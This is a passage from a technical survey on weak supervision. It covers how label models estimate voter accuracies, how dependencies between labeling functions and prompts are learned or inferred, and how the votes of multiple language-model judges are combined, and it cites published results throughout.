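$$P(x,y)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_k\theta_kh_k(x,y)\Big).$$

Each $h_k$ is a simple feature of the votes and the correct label, and its weight $\theta_k$ measures how strongly that feature shapes the votes. For example, the weight on $x_iy$ reflects the accuracy of function $i$. The user lists pairs of functions that are related, and each pair adds one or two features:

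| Type of link | Example | Effect of the added features |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | One rule searches for a word, another for its dictionary form | Makes the two votes more likely to match |
| Fixing | "Good" votes positive, "not good" votes negative | The second function votes only when the first does, and corrects its mistakes |
| Reinforcing | "Awful" and "truly awful" both vote negative | The second function votes only when the first does, and both are right |
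| Exclusive | Two rules that never apply to the same item | Makes it unlikely that both vote |

The user declares only that a link exists, and the fit determines its strength. A "similar" link acts like a coupling that is the same for both labels, so it changes the final labels only by changing the vote weights.

Letting developers declare such links raised the F1 score by 2.3 points on a task that used 12 labeling functions to find disease names in text. Ratner and colleagues also prove that the number of unlabeled items needed for a given error grows at the same rate as the number of labeled items needed in ordinary training. The version of this theorem for independent functions assumes that the model is correct, that every function is 80% to 90% accurate, and that each votes on 30% to 50% of the items. Those accuracies are well above the 60% at which the near-copies caused trouble.

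Users can't be expected to find every dependency, because a hundred functions form 4,950 pairs and several people may have written them. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a collaborator who had paired every rule about the words in a sentence with a rule about their dictionary forms. The two versions often voted identically, which significantly degraded the results before anyone noticed.

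### Predicting each voter from the others

Bach and colleagues look for links by trying to predict each voter's vote from all the other votes. Ordinary prediction would link every pair of competent voters, since their votes are correlated through the correct answer. Their method therefore includes the correct answer in the prediction as an unknown and sums over its possible values. For voter $i$, it minimizes

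$$-\sum_t\log\sum_{y}P_\theta\big(x_{ti},\,y\mid x_{t,-i}\big)+\varepsilon\sum_k|\theta_k|,$$

where $x_{t,-i}$ stands for the other voters' votes on item $t$. The first term is small when the model predicts voter $i$ well. The second is an *L1 penalty*, which charges for the total size of the weights and pushes a weight to exactly zero unless it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself. After doing this for every voter in turn, the method keeps the links whose weights are larger than $\varepsilon$ and passes them to the label model.

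Only the vote $x_{ti}$ and the label $y$ vary in each term, so the computer can sum over their values exactly. Fitting every possible link at once requires random sampling and took more than 40 minutes for 100 voters, compared with 15 seconds for the new method.

If only pairwise links are possible, the method recovers exactly the right set of links with probability at least $1-\delta$ when the number of items is at least

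$$\frac{64\,m}{c^2\kappa^2}\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of voters, $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the size of every nonzero weight, and $c$ measures how much seeing a voter's own vote helps in estimating its weights. The guarantee requires the true distribution to belong to the model family. It also requires $c$ to be positive for every set of weights under consideration, so that the votes carry enough information about the truth. In simulations, the method needed far fewer items than the guarantee requires, but the simulated voters were correct about 88% of the time when they voted, and few of them were linked.

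Bach and colleagues then tried the method on three tasks for which users had written labeling functions without declaring any links. These are the F1 scores of classifiers trained on the resulting labels:

| Task | Functions | Links found | Share of all pairs | F1 assuming independence | F1 with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 233 | 315 | 1.2% | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 21 | 4.0% | 54.6 | 55.9 |
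| Polarity of electronic parts | 12 | 32 | 48.5% | 88.1 | 88.7 |

The gain was largest for disease names, where many functions looked up the same branches of a medical ontology in slightly different ways. In another test, Bach and colleagues added copies of a function that voted at random. With more copies, the independence-based model became more confident that they were accurate. The model with learned links detected the dependence between the copies, so they didn't outvote the real functions.

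### Taking the truth out of the covariances

Other methods use the *inverse covariance matrix*, the inverse of the matrix of covariances between all pairs of variables. An entry is zero when two variables are unrelated once all the others are held fixed. For votes, this holds exactly if the linked voters form separate clusters connected only through the correct label. An analyst who could include that label as a variable could then read the links directly from the inverse.

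Without the correct label, the analyst can only invert the covariances $\Sigma$ of the votes. Ratner, Hancock and colleagues (2018), in *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision*, use a standard matrix identity to show what the missing label does:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=K-zz^{\mathsf T}.$$

The matrix $K$ is the voters' part of the full inverse, so its entry for every unlinked pair is zero. The vector $z$ has one number per voter and depends on how each vote varies with the truth. For an unlinked pair, the observed entry of $\Sigma^{-1}$ is therefore $-z_iz_j$.

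The four voters at the start of this section show how this works. Voters 2 and 3 are the near-copies, and the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ are:

| Pair | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | −0.072 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.616 |
| 2 and 4, 3 and 4 | −0.030 |
| 2 and 3 | −4.729 |

If the analyst knows that voters 2 and 3 are linked, the analyst can ignore the last entry. The others give $z_1z_2=0.072$, $z_1z_4=0.616$ and $z_2z_4=0.030$, and the same calculation as in the three-voter formula then gives $z_1\approx1.21$. Rescaling $z$ using the share of items with each label recovers the correct accuracies.

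Each declared link removes an equation, so too many links can leave the accuracies undetermined. Ratner and colleagues' software tests for this by taking logarithms, which turns the equations into a linear system, and checking whether that system has a unique solution. With only the first three voters and the known link, two equations remain for three unknowns, so the solution isn't unique. If at least one voter is independent of all the others, the usual assumption that voters are better than chance on average still rules out the solution with the labels swapped.

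With a correct and solvable graph, the error in the estimated accuracies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of items halves it. In simulations, the method recovered the accuracies even with many links, while a model that assumed independence failed. On three real text-classification tasks, classifiers trained with this method were 71.8% accurate on average, compared with 67.7% for the original data-programming method and 65.0% for majority vote. These results are harder to interpret because the method also combined labels at different levels of detail and allowed for functions that only vote for one class. Ratner and colleagues attribute 1.3 points to the first change and 2.8 to the second, and they don't report a separate gain from modeling links.

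### Splitting links from the truth

Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, use the same identity when the links are unknown. They look for a *sparse* matrix $S$, meaning one with few nonzero entries, and a low-rank matrix $L$ such that $S-L$ is close to $\Sigma^{-1}$. The sparse part should contain the links between voters, and the low-rank part the effect of the truth. The method minimizes

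$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big((S-L)\Sigma(S-L)\big)-\operatorname{tr}(S-L)+\lambda\big(\gamma\|S\|_1+\|L\|_*\big),$$

while requiring $S-L$ to be positive definite and $L$ to be positive semidefinite. Without the penalties, the minimum is exactly $S-L=\Sigma^{-1}$. The term $\|S\|_1$ is an L1 penalty that keeps the links few. The term $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $L$, which keeps its rank low. The number $\gamma$ sets the price of links relative to the price of shared causes. A final threshold removes small entries of $S$, and the pairs that remain become links in the label model.

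The matrix in the four-voter example can be split in two ways, each with exactly one link. The more obvious split links voters 2 and 3. In the other, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are both about 2.17, so their product explains the voters' entry of −4.729 without a link, but the entry for voters 1 and 4 then needs one. This second split treats the near-copies as independent experts and the two good voters as sharing their mistakes. Preferring fewer links can't decide between the splits, and the outcome depends on $\gamma$.

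More voters can break the tie between the two accounts. With ten good, independent voters and one pair of near-copies, the true account needs one link, while the false one needs 45, one for every pair of good voters. But if ten voters follow a shared bias and only two independently follow the truth, the account with one link is the false one, in which the bias is treated as the truth. Preferring the account with fewer links therefore helps only if most of the voters' agreement comes from the truth.

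Varma and colleagues prove that the split is unique if the number of voters is at least

$$40.96\,d^2\left(\frac{c_{\max}a_{\max}}{c_{\min}a_{\min}}\right)^2,$$

where $d$ is the largest number of links that any voter has, the $a$'s are the smallest and largest covariances between a vote and the truth, and the $c$'s are the smallest and largest covariances between votes. Even with one link per voter and no variation in the covariances, this requires 41 voters. The real tasks in the paper had between 3 and 33. The condition is sufficient, not necessary, so the method may still find the right links with fewer voters, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

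The paper's other theorems concern how many items the method needs. In Bach and colleagues' guarantee, this number grows in proportion to $m\log m$ for $m$ voters. Varma and colleagues reduce it to $d^2m^\tau$, with $\tau$ between 0 and 1, when there aren't too many clusters of linked voters and some links within the clusters are stronger than others. If one cluster dominates the rest, the requirement falls to $d^2\log m$, which matches the best possible rate with labels. A dominant cluster is also the kind of dependence that is easiest to confuse with the truth, but the theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the truth and the links are distinguishable.

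The gains on real tasks were larger than those of Bach and colleagues' method. These are again the F1 scores of classifiers trained on the labels:

| Task | Voters | Majority vote | Independence | Bach and colleagues | Varma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive bone tumors | 17 | 65.7 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 47.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.8 |
| Action or romantic films | 5 | 55.2 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
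| Images that contain a person | 3 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 63.9 |

On three of the four tasks, adding links helped more than switching from majority vote to a label model that assumes independence. Some of the links also make sense. In the bone-tumor task, the method found one group of three heuristics about the sharpness of the tumor's edge and another of three about its shape.

The result for images containing a person is puzzling, however. The method found one link among three voters and gained 4.4 points. But as with the near-copies, a model that assumes conditional independence can usually reproduce the covariances of three voters exactly. Whether a link appears, and between which voters, therefore depends on the penalties, and the votes alone can't have shown that the link was real.

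### A second factor that everyone shares

Subtracting one low-rank part assumes that the truth is the only thing that all the voters have in common. To see what happens otherwise, suppose each item has a second hidden property $z=\pm1$, such as whether an answer is long or short, which is balanced and unrelated to the correct label $y=\pm1$. Let voter $i$ vote $+1$ with probability $(1+a_iy+g_iz)/2$, independently given $y$ and $z$. The average product of two votes is then

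$$\mathbb E[x_ix_j]=a_ia_j+g_ig_j.$$

If every voter's response to the second property is the same multiple of its response to the truth, the two terms cannot be separated. For example, with $a_i=0.4$ and $g_i=0.3$ for everyone, every average product is $0.4^2+0.3^2=0.25$. Voters who are 70% accurate then look 75% accurate, and the method finds no links even though every pair of voters is dependent.

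If the voters respond differently, the low-rank part has rank two. Suppose voters 1 to 3 have $a=0.6$ and $g=0.2$, while voters 4 to 6 have $a=0.2$ and $g=0.6$. The first group is 80% accurate and the second 60%. The average product is 0.40 for two voters from the same group and 0.24 for voters from different groups. With a single shared cause, there are several ways to explain these numbers exactly:

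| Where the links are | Number of links | Implied accuracy, voters 1–3 | Implied accuracy, voters 4–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within both groups | 6 | 74% | 74% |
| Among voters 4–6 only | 3 | 82% | 69% |
| Among voters 1–3 only | 3 | 69% | 82% |
| *True accuracies* | | *80%* | *60%* |

The two explanations with three links are equally sparse, but one of them swaps the two groups of voters. It is impossible to tell from the votes alone which explanation is correct, because exchanging the roles of $y$ and $z$ leaves the probability of every row of votes unchanged. The choice matters because a majority vote among voters 1 to 3 is right on 87.8% of items, while one among voters 4 to 6 is right on 59.4%. A majority vote among all six, with ties broken at random, is right on 74.6%.

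Varma and colleagues' objective penalizes the rank of $L$ but doesn't fix it at one. With a high enough $\gamma$, the method puts both hidden properties into $L$ and finds no links, so the label model assumes conditional independence. At a lower $\gamma$, the method links the voters within each group and gives all six the same accuracy. To use both shared causes, an analyst needs a label model that can represent both, such as CARE, and a reason to treat one of them as the true label.

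The methods in this section all assume, in some form, that dependence between voters is either sparse or known in advance. Sparsity was a reasonable guess for 233 rules that searched a medical ontology. It is much less plausible for panels of language-model judges, which are trained on largely the same text and make correlated errors even across model families.

### Evidence from code and prompts

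If the votes can't show which voters depend on each other, the way the voters were built might. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2017) presents Coral, a system that reads the source code of labeling functions. Users write code to extract measurements from each item, such as the area, perimeter and total brightness of a tumor. They then write the labeling functions, which are heuristics that use these measurements. If two functions use the same measurement, Coral treats them as dependent.

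Coral also traces how the measurements are computed. For example, one heuristic may use the perimeter and another a ratio. If the code computes the ratio from perimeter and brightness, Coral links the two heuristics even though they have no input in common. This requires no votes, and finding a group of five related heuristics is as easy as finding a pair. Learning groups of that size from votes takes far more data.

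Inferring dependencies from code can produce a false link when two heuristics share a measurement that never varies. It can also miss a real link when they use separate but related measurements, such as a tumor's area and perimeter. Coral can therefore add a term for similarity between measurements, which it estimates from data. The number of items it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of heuristics plus the number of these similarities.

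On two image and video tasks in which several heuristics shared measurements, classifiers trained on Coral's labels beat those trained on labels from a model that assumes independence by 2.9 and 3.8 F1 points. Bach and colleagues' method did no better than independence on either task, because there was too little data to reveal links among groups of three or more heuristics. On the mammogram task, however, each heuristic used a different measurement, so there were no links to find in the code, and learning the structure from votes worked better than using the code alone. Coral matched the learned structure once it also used similarities between the measurements, and both beat independence by 1.1 accuracy points.

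Prompts have no code to trace, but their wording may help show which ones depend on each other. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied labeling functions that each ask a language model a question, such as whether a comment asks the reader to subscribe to a channel. They fed each prompt to T0++, an 11-billion-parameter model, and used the numbers in its last hidden layer to summarize the prompt's meaning. If two summaries are very similar, the method either deletes one of the prompts or adds a link between them.

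The method assumes that the two least similar prompts are independent of each other and of all the rest. Every other prompt then forms a conditionally independent triplet with these two, which ensures that the accuracies have a unique solution. That solution is correct only if the independence assumption holds.

Su and colleagues used prompts that earlier researchers had translated from the coded labeling functions in *WRENCH* (2021), a standard benchmark for weak supervision. The table gives accuracy for the first task and F1 for the others, averaged over five runs:

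| Task | Prompts | No links | Links learned from votes | Links and deletions based on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments on YouTube | 10 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| Spam text messages | 73 | 90.0 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| Married couples in the news | 11 | 52.1 | 63.9 | 64.8 |

The links learned from votes came from Varma and colleagues' 2019 method. They lowered accuracy on YouTube comments, but the standard errors there are too large for any of the differences to be clear. The gain on married couples is much too large to be noise, and links without any deletions account for nearly all of it. Several of the prompts for married couples are near-paraphrases of each other, such as whether two people are married and whether they got married.

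Su and colleagues also increased the redundancy by adding a new voter for each prompt, made by translating the prompt into another language and back. On the married-couples task, the F1 score without links fell from 52.1 to 31.0, while their method reached 58.9. But handling links can be slow. With the 73 prompts for text messages, adding a single link raised the time to fit the label model from under a second to about 1,700 seconds.

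Comparing prompts reveals which questions are alike, but the same model, T0++, answered all of them. If it misreads a certain kind of comment, its answers to very different questions may all be wrong on those comments. Every voter would then share a source of error, including the two that the method assumes are independent.

### The cost of unnecessary links

Later fitting can shrink the weight of an unnecessary link but can't add a missing one, which is a reason to include every plausible link. Bach and colleagues tuned their method partly on this reasoning. However, an unnecessary link also makes the voters' accuracies harder to determine, because it adds another possible explanation for their agreement.

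If the analyst wrongly allows for a link between voters 2 and 3 in the example of the three independent voters with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the agreement between those two no longer gives an equation for their accuracies. The remaining equations are $a_1a_2=0.48$ and $a_1a_3=0.32$. Voter 1's accuracy could then be anything from about 82% to 100%, and even unlimited votes can't narrow the range. With more voters, one extra link does less harm because other pairs can still determine the accuracies, but many extra links can again leave them undetermined.

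Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski measured this harm on real data in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021). They wrote 135 labeling functions for movie reviews, each of which looked for one or two words, and 85 to distinguish professors' biographies from teachers'. They then used the correct labels to rank possible links between functions by the apparent strength of the evidence for each, and added the links to the label model in that order, strongest first. The links were sensible. For example, the function that looked for "not worth" corrected the one that looked for "worth".

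On the movie reviews, Rühling Cachay and colleagues found that adding the strongest 5 to 15 links helped by less than half a point of ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that the trained classifier ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Adding more links made the classifier increasingly worse, until it scored as much as 8 points lower than with no links. Links found by Bach and colleagues' method also made the results worse.

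They suspect that the labeling functions were already close to conditionally independent. Their way of ranking links may have contributed. The ranking counts how often a pattern occurs, such as two positive words both appearing in a positive review, without subtracting how often independent functions would produce it. The top-ranked link of one type joined "best" and "great", common words that would often appear together in positive reviews even if neither made the other more likely. If the functions were nearly independent, the experiment shows the harm from modeling dependence that is mostly absent, and is weaker evidence about links between functions that do share their mistakes.

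Many of these links were also of more complicated kinds than simple agreement between two voters. The fixing links, for example, involve the correct label, so they enter the log-odds of the truth directly. Rühling Cachay and colleagues prove that adding links changes the probability of a label by at most

$$\tfrac12\|\mu_1-\theta\|_1+\tfrac14\|\mu_2\|_1,$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu_1$ are the accuracy weights without and with the links, and $\mu_2$ contains the weights of the links themselves. The second term grows as the model gives weight to more links, whether or not they are real. The bound only limits the possible damage, and Rühling Cachay and colleagues leave an exact explanation of the harm to future work.

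These findings are hard to reconcile fully with the gains reported for learned links. Those gains come mainly from a series of Stanford papers that each tested their own method on a handful of tasks. The gains are also for classifiers trained on the labels, and such classifiers can correct some of the labels' mistakes. In tagging people and organizations, for instance, Ratner and colleagues' label model was 75.2% accurate, while the classifier trained on its output was 82.2% accurate. An analyst who needs the labels themselves can't assume that they improve as much as the classifier's score.

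The size of the true dependence probably explains part of the disagreement. Accuracy fell sharply when the model ignored links between deliberate duplicates or near-paraphrases, but it also fell when the model linked functions that looked for different words. An analyst without labels doesn't know which situation applies. Rühling Cachay and colleagues therefore advise starting without complicated links and comparing label models on a small labeled validation set. Su and colleagues used such sets, of 120 to 2,811 items, to decide how many prompts to delete and how many links to add.

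## Independence-based models applied to language-model votes

Su and colleagues modeled links between prompts, but much of the work on combining language-model votes assumes conditional independence or allows for very little dependence. These methods still tend to beat the majority vote because language models and prompts differ a lot in accuracy. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from estimating accuracy well, and how the gain changes when voters share mistakes.

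### Prompts as voters

Smith, Fries and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models in the Loop*, turned the hand-coded labeling functions for three WRENCH tasks into questions for a language model. For example, a rule that looked for the phrase "check out" in YouTube comments became a question about whether the comment contains those words. A "yes" counted as a vote for spam and a "no" as an abstention. They combined the votes with FlyingSquid, apparently without declaring any links between prompts, and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. These are the classifiers' scores when T0++ answered the questions:

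| Task | One direct question | Several questions | Hand-coded rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments on YouTube (accuracy) | 58.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Spam text messages (F1) | 83.2 | 91.8 | 92.4 |
| Married couples in the news (F1) | 41.5 | 62.9 | 37.9 |

The first column comes from asking the model directly, for instance, "Is the following comment spam?" The large gains over that column show that asking several narrower questions helps, but not that the label model combined the answers better than a majority vote would have. For the hand-coded rules, Smith and colleagues used a majority vote because it had worked best on all three tasks.

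Asking three smaller GPT-3 models several questions lowered the score in four of nine cases. Smith and colleagues found that one of these models, Babbage, gave strongly correlated answers to different prompts, while T0++ made fewer shared mistakes. The smaller models also answered some prompts the same way for every item, and such prompts add little information about the correct answer.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) compared a label model with the majority vote on the same prompts. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, rewrite each input as a question and then answer it. Varying the examples in the prompt and the style of question gave three to six votes per item. In preliminary tests on three tasks, both prompts in a pair were wrong on an average of about 40% of the items that at least one of them got wrong. For two independent prompts that are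 each right 60% of the time, the share would be 25%.

To allow for this, they ran Varma and colleagues' method for finding links, but kept at most one link per task, the strongest. If the method found links everywhere, they kept none. They then estimated the accuracies with Ratner and colleagues' method. The results on 15 tasks were as follows:

| Task | Majority vote | Label model, no links | Label model, at most one link |
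|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one text implies another | 66.0 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Choosing the ending of a story | 87.9 | 82.2 | 87.8 |
| Average of all 15 tasks | 69.2 | 68.8 | 70.1 |

On average, the label model that assumes independence did slightly worse than the majority vote, and adding a single link put it about one point ahead. Most of that gain comes from the text-implication task. Without that task, the average gain is 0.4 points. The task's test set had 277 items, so its gain of 9.1 points is about 25 items.

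The gain on text implication is probably real, though. When Arora and colleagues gave a different model, T0, ten publicly available prompts for the same task, their method again beat the majority vote by 9.1 points, while on three other tasks it gained at most 0.9. Weights based on accuracy alone also could not explain the result for GPT-J. A vote weighted by each prompt's accuracy, measured on 1,000 labeled examples, reached only 71.4% on text implication. The label model with one link scored higher without using any labels.

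### Weights from agreement between models

More recent work combines the answers of different models instead of different prompts. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, start from questions with $K$ options and shuffle the options at random. Each option is then equally likely to be correct, and each model's wrong answers fall equally often on every wrong position. This makes the one-coin model a reasonable description of each model taken separately. If the models are also conditionally independent, the best rule is a weighted vote with weights

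$$w_i=\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the accuracy of model $i$. Ai and colleagues call this rule *Optimal Weight*, or OW. With two options, it is the log-odds rule for voters of known accuracy. With four, a model that is right 25% of the time gets weight zero, and one that is right 60% of the time gets a weight of 1.50 instead of 0.41, because agreement on a correct answer is less likely to be a coincidence.

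Shuffling the answer options does not affect whether two models make the same mistake. If both favor the same wrong option, they will both choose it wherever it appears. The symmetry that Ai and colleagues get from shuffling holds for each model's errors but does not determine how the errors of different models are related, so they also need to assume conditional independence.

They propose two ways to estimate the accuracies without labels. The first, OW-L, uses the fact that two conditionally independent models should agree with probability

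$$g_{ij}=p_ip_j+\frac{(1-p_i)(1-p_j)}{K-1}.$$

The first method finds the accuracies that best reproduce how often each model gives each answer, given another model's answer. With two options, this amounts to solving the equations behind the three-voter formula by least squares. The second, OW-I, labels every item using the *Inverse Surprising Popularity* (ISP) rule, then scores each model against those labels. This resembles a single round of EM that starts from ISP's answers instead of the majority vote.

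ISP adapts an idea from research on human crowds, which is to choose the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. Ai and colleagues replace people's predictions with frequencies from the table of votes. Let $P_{ij}(s\mid a)$ be how often model $i$ answers $s$ when model $j$ answers $a$. If $n_s$ of the $m$ models chose $s$ on the current item and $v_j$ is model $j$'s vote, ISP picks the option with the largest value of

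$$n_s-\sum_i\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{a\ne v_j}P_{ij}(s\mid a).$$

The subtracted term is the predicted popularity of $s$. Unusually, the prediction uses the answers that model $j$ did *not* give. Predicting from the answer it did give leads to the original "surprisingly popular" rule.

With two options, ISP reduces to a vote that weights each model by its average agreement rate with the others. If model $j$ chose $s$, the prediction for model $i$ uses the other option, so it adds $1-g_{ij}$ to the predicted popularity of $s$ and $g_{ij}$ to that of the other option. Together with its own vote, model $j$ therefore moves the balance toward $s$ by 1 plus the average of $2g_{ij}-1$, which is twice its average agreement rate. The original rule instead weights each model by how often it disagrees with the others.

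If every pair of models agrees at least as often as chance, ISP's largest weight is at most twice its smallest with two answer options, and at most a third larger with four. With four models, ISP can therefore change the majority vote's answer only when there is a tie. In one simulation by Ai and colleagues, four independent voters answered two-option questions with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The majority vote, with ties broken at random, was right 85.1% of the time, ISP 90.5%, and a weighted vote that used the true accuracies 91.4%. The four voters split two against two on about 21% of questions, and ISP's entire gain over the majority vote comes from those ties.

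Ai and colleagues prove that ISP outperforms the majority vote "in expectation", meaning that the correct answer leads by a larger expected margin, not that it wins more often. For example, if three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, ISP weights them equally and makes the same decisions as the majority vote. The expected margin, as the theorem measures it, still rises from 0.90 to 1.22, because ISP increases all the weights by the same factor.

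#### Comparison with the Dawid–Skene model

The real tests used eight models, a stronger and a weaker one from each of the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. All are now old (the strongest was GPT-4o). Choosing one model per family gives 16 panels of four. The panels judged which of two responses was better (UltraFeedback), answered four-option exam questions (MMLU), and predicted whether mothers in an Indian health program would listen to its next phone message (ARMMAN). The average accuracies over the 16 panels were:

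| Task | Items | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | ISP | OW-I | OW-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 56,380 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.9 |
| MMLU | 109,820 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 | 86.7 |
| ARMMAN | 11,785 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 82.6 |

The Dawid–Skene model achieves a large part of the improvement over the majority vote and does about as well as ISP. OW-I and OW-L score about a point higher, except on ARMMAN, where OW-L's lead is larger. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the gap, because with two options and four voters the Dawid–Skene model has only nine unknowns to estimate from thousands of items. The one-coin model is less realistic for the weaker language models, some of which favored one position. On ARMMAN, GPT-3.5 chose the first option 76% of the time and the smaller Qwen model chose it 21% of the time. A plausible explanation for OW's advantage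 is that the votes violate the assumptions of both models and the two fitting methods respond differently to the violations.

OW-L's results on ARMMAN show one way this can happen. All four panels that included both GPT-3.5 and Phi-4 scored exactly 84.30%, whichever Qwen and Llama models joined them. This suggests that OW-L gave one model enough weight to decide nearly every item by itself. In the panel where the other models were weakest, this raised accuracy from 70.1% under the majority vote to 84.3%, the largest gain in the study. Three of the four panels with GPT-3.5 and the smaller Phi model scored exactly 74.48%, and the majority vote did slightly better in one of those three. On ARMMAN, the Dawid–Skene model beat OW-L on one panel and OW-I on two, although Ai and colleagues report that both methods consistently beat it.

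With the strongest model from each family, there was less to gain:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | OW-L | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21 | 73.08 | 73.66 | 73.14 |
| MMLU | 89.32 | 90.10 | 90.37 | 91.02 |
| ARMMAN | 85.24 | 85.49 | 85.78 | 85.32 |

An analyst without labels wouldn't know which model was best, so matching it is already useful.

Adding the four weaker models to this panel lowered OW-L's accuracy from 73.66% to 72.44% on UltraFeedback, from 90.37% to 88.49% on MMLU, and from 85.78% to 85.10% on ARMMAN. If the models were conditionally independent and their weights were right, extra voters could not reduce accuracy, because a useless voter would get zero weight. So either the estimated accuracies were wrong or the models shared mistakes, which would also distort the estimates.

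On 13,886 of the MMLU questions, about one in eight, at least two of the four strong models chose the same wrong option, which is direct evidence of shared mistakes. The majority vote was right on 17.2% of these questions, ISP on 18.7% and OW-L on 24.8%. The correct answer can have at most two of the four votes on these questions, so the majority vote could be right only when there was a tie. Ai and colleagues point out that OW-L's gain is larger here than on MMLU as a whole, but it still gets about three quarters of these questions wrong.

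Other tests in the same paper used panels made up of a strong and a weak model from each of two families, to see whether the methods could handle correlated voters. The methods beat the majority vote by up to 7.7 points. But these panels mix models of very different accuracy, which is where weighting helps most, and a strong and a weak model from the same family are not close to being copies of each other. The tests did not include the Dawid–Skene model.

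In their theory, Ai and colleagues relax conditional independence by letting questions vary in difficulty, as in GLAD. The best rule is still a weighted vote, with each model's ability as its weight, and the weights don't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. But varying difficulty can't account for questions that lead several models to the same wrong answer. OW-L also estimates accuracy from equations that ignore difficulty, so an analyst using this result would need another way to estimate the abilities.

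In the earlier example with two near-copies, OW-L would repeat the Dawid–Skene model's error because it fits the same agreement rates. ISP would give the near-copies a weight of 0.77 each (their average agreement rate) and the 90%-accurate voter a weight of 0.58.

### Small evaluation sets

The panels in those tests each voted on at least 11,000 items. People who use language models as judges often have far fewer, because they want to check the judges against human ratings, which are expensive. With so few items, the number of quantities to estimate can matter more than whether the statistical model is realistic.

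Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, proposes a model for judges who rate items on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. Each item $t$ has an unobserved quality $\theta_t$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. Judge $i$ gives it a rating of at least $k$ with probability

$$P(x_{ti}\ge k\mid\theta_t)=\sigma(\alpha_i\theta_t-\beta_{ik}),\qquad k=2,\dots,K.$$

The *sensitivity* $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly the judge's ratings respond to quality. The *thresholds* $\beta_{ik}$ describe how the judge uses the scale, so a harsh judge has high thresholds. These are the parameters of the *graded-response model*, which psychologists developed for tests and questionnaires.

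For example, suppose two judges both have thresholds of −3, −1, 1 and 3, but one has a sensitivity of 2 and the other of 0.5. They treat an item of average quality alike, but not one that is a standard deviation better:

| | Rating 1 | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 | Rating 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average item, either judge | 5% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| Better item, sensitivity 2 | 1% | 4% | 22% | 46% | 27% |
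| Better item, sensitivity 0.5 | 3% | 15% | 44% | 30% | 8% |

A rating of 5 from the first judge is good evidence of high quality, and much stronger evidence than a 5 from the second. In the final estimate, each judge's weight is approximately proportional to the square of its sensitivity. AGORA also uses a prior that pulls the sensitivities of uninformative judges toward zero. Like the Dawid–Skene model, AGORA fits its parameters with EM and multiplies the judges' probabilities, so it assumes their ratings are independent given the item's quality.

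On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model gives each judge a confusion matrix with 25 entries. Each row sums to one, so 20 entries per judge are free, or 100 for five judges. AGORA uses one sensitivity and four thresholds per judge, or 25 parameters for five judges. If the five judges each rate 50 items, there are 250 ratings, or 2.5 per free entry for Dawid–Skene and ten per parameter for AGORA.

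The ratings are also spread unevenly. The Dawid–Skene model can estimate how often a judge gives a 2 to an item that deserves a 1 only from items that deserve a 1, and there may be two or three of them. On SummEval, a set of news summaries that experts rated from 1 to 5, Ahn found that 25% of confusion-matrix entries were based on fewer than five ratings when all 1,600 summaries were used, and 86% when 50 were used. A sensitivity, by contrast, applies at every level of quality, so every item helps to estimate it.

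Ahn measured the results by *rank correlation*, which is 1 when the combined scores put the items in the same order as the human ratings and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models from different families. For the smaller size, Ahn averaged over 50 random subsets of 50 summaries:

| Method | 1,600 summaries | 50 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 0.521 | 0.526 |
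| Average without the highest and lowest rating | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| GLAD | 0.545 | 0.543 |
| MACE | 0.533 | 0.546 |
| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 |

The plain average has no parameters to fit, so it is a useful baseline at both sizes. The Dawid–Skene model's advantage over this baseline shrinks from 0.034 to 0.003, while AGORA's shrinks only from 0.035 to 0.024.

The results for GLAD and MACE support the parameter-count explanation. MACE describes each voter by how often it answers competently and what it tends to answer otherwise. Both models have fewer parameters than the Dawid–Skene model, and neither lost much on 50 items, even though they also ignore the order of the ratings. Some of the Dawid–Skene model's loss may still come from Ahn's setup, which ran EM for ten rounds and treated the five ratings as unrelated categories. A prior that adds imaginary ratings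 to every row, like the one Pullin and colleagues used for the anaesthetists, might have recovered part of that loss.

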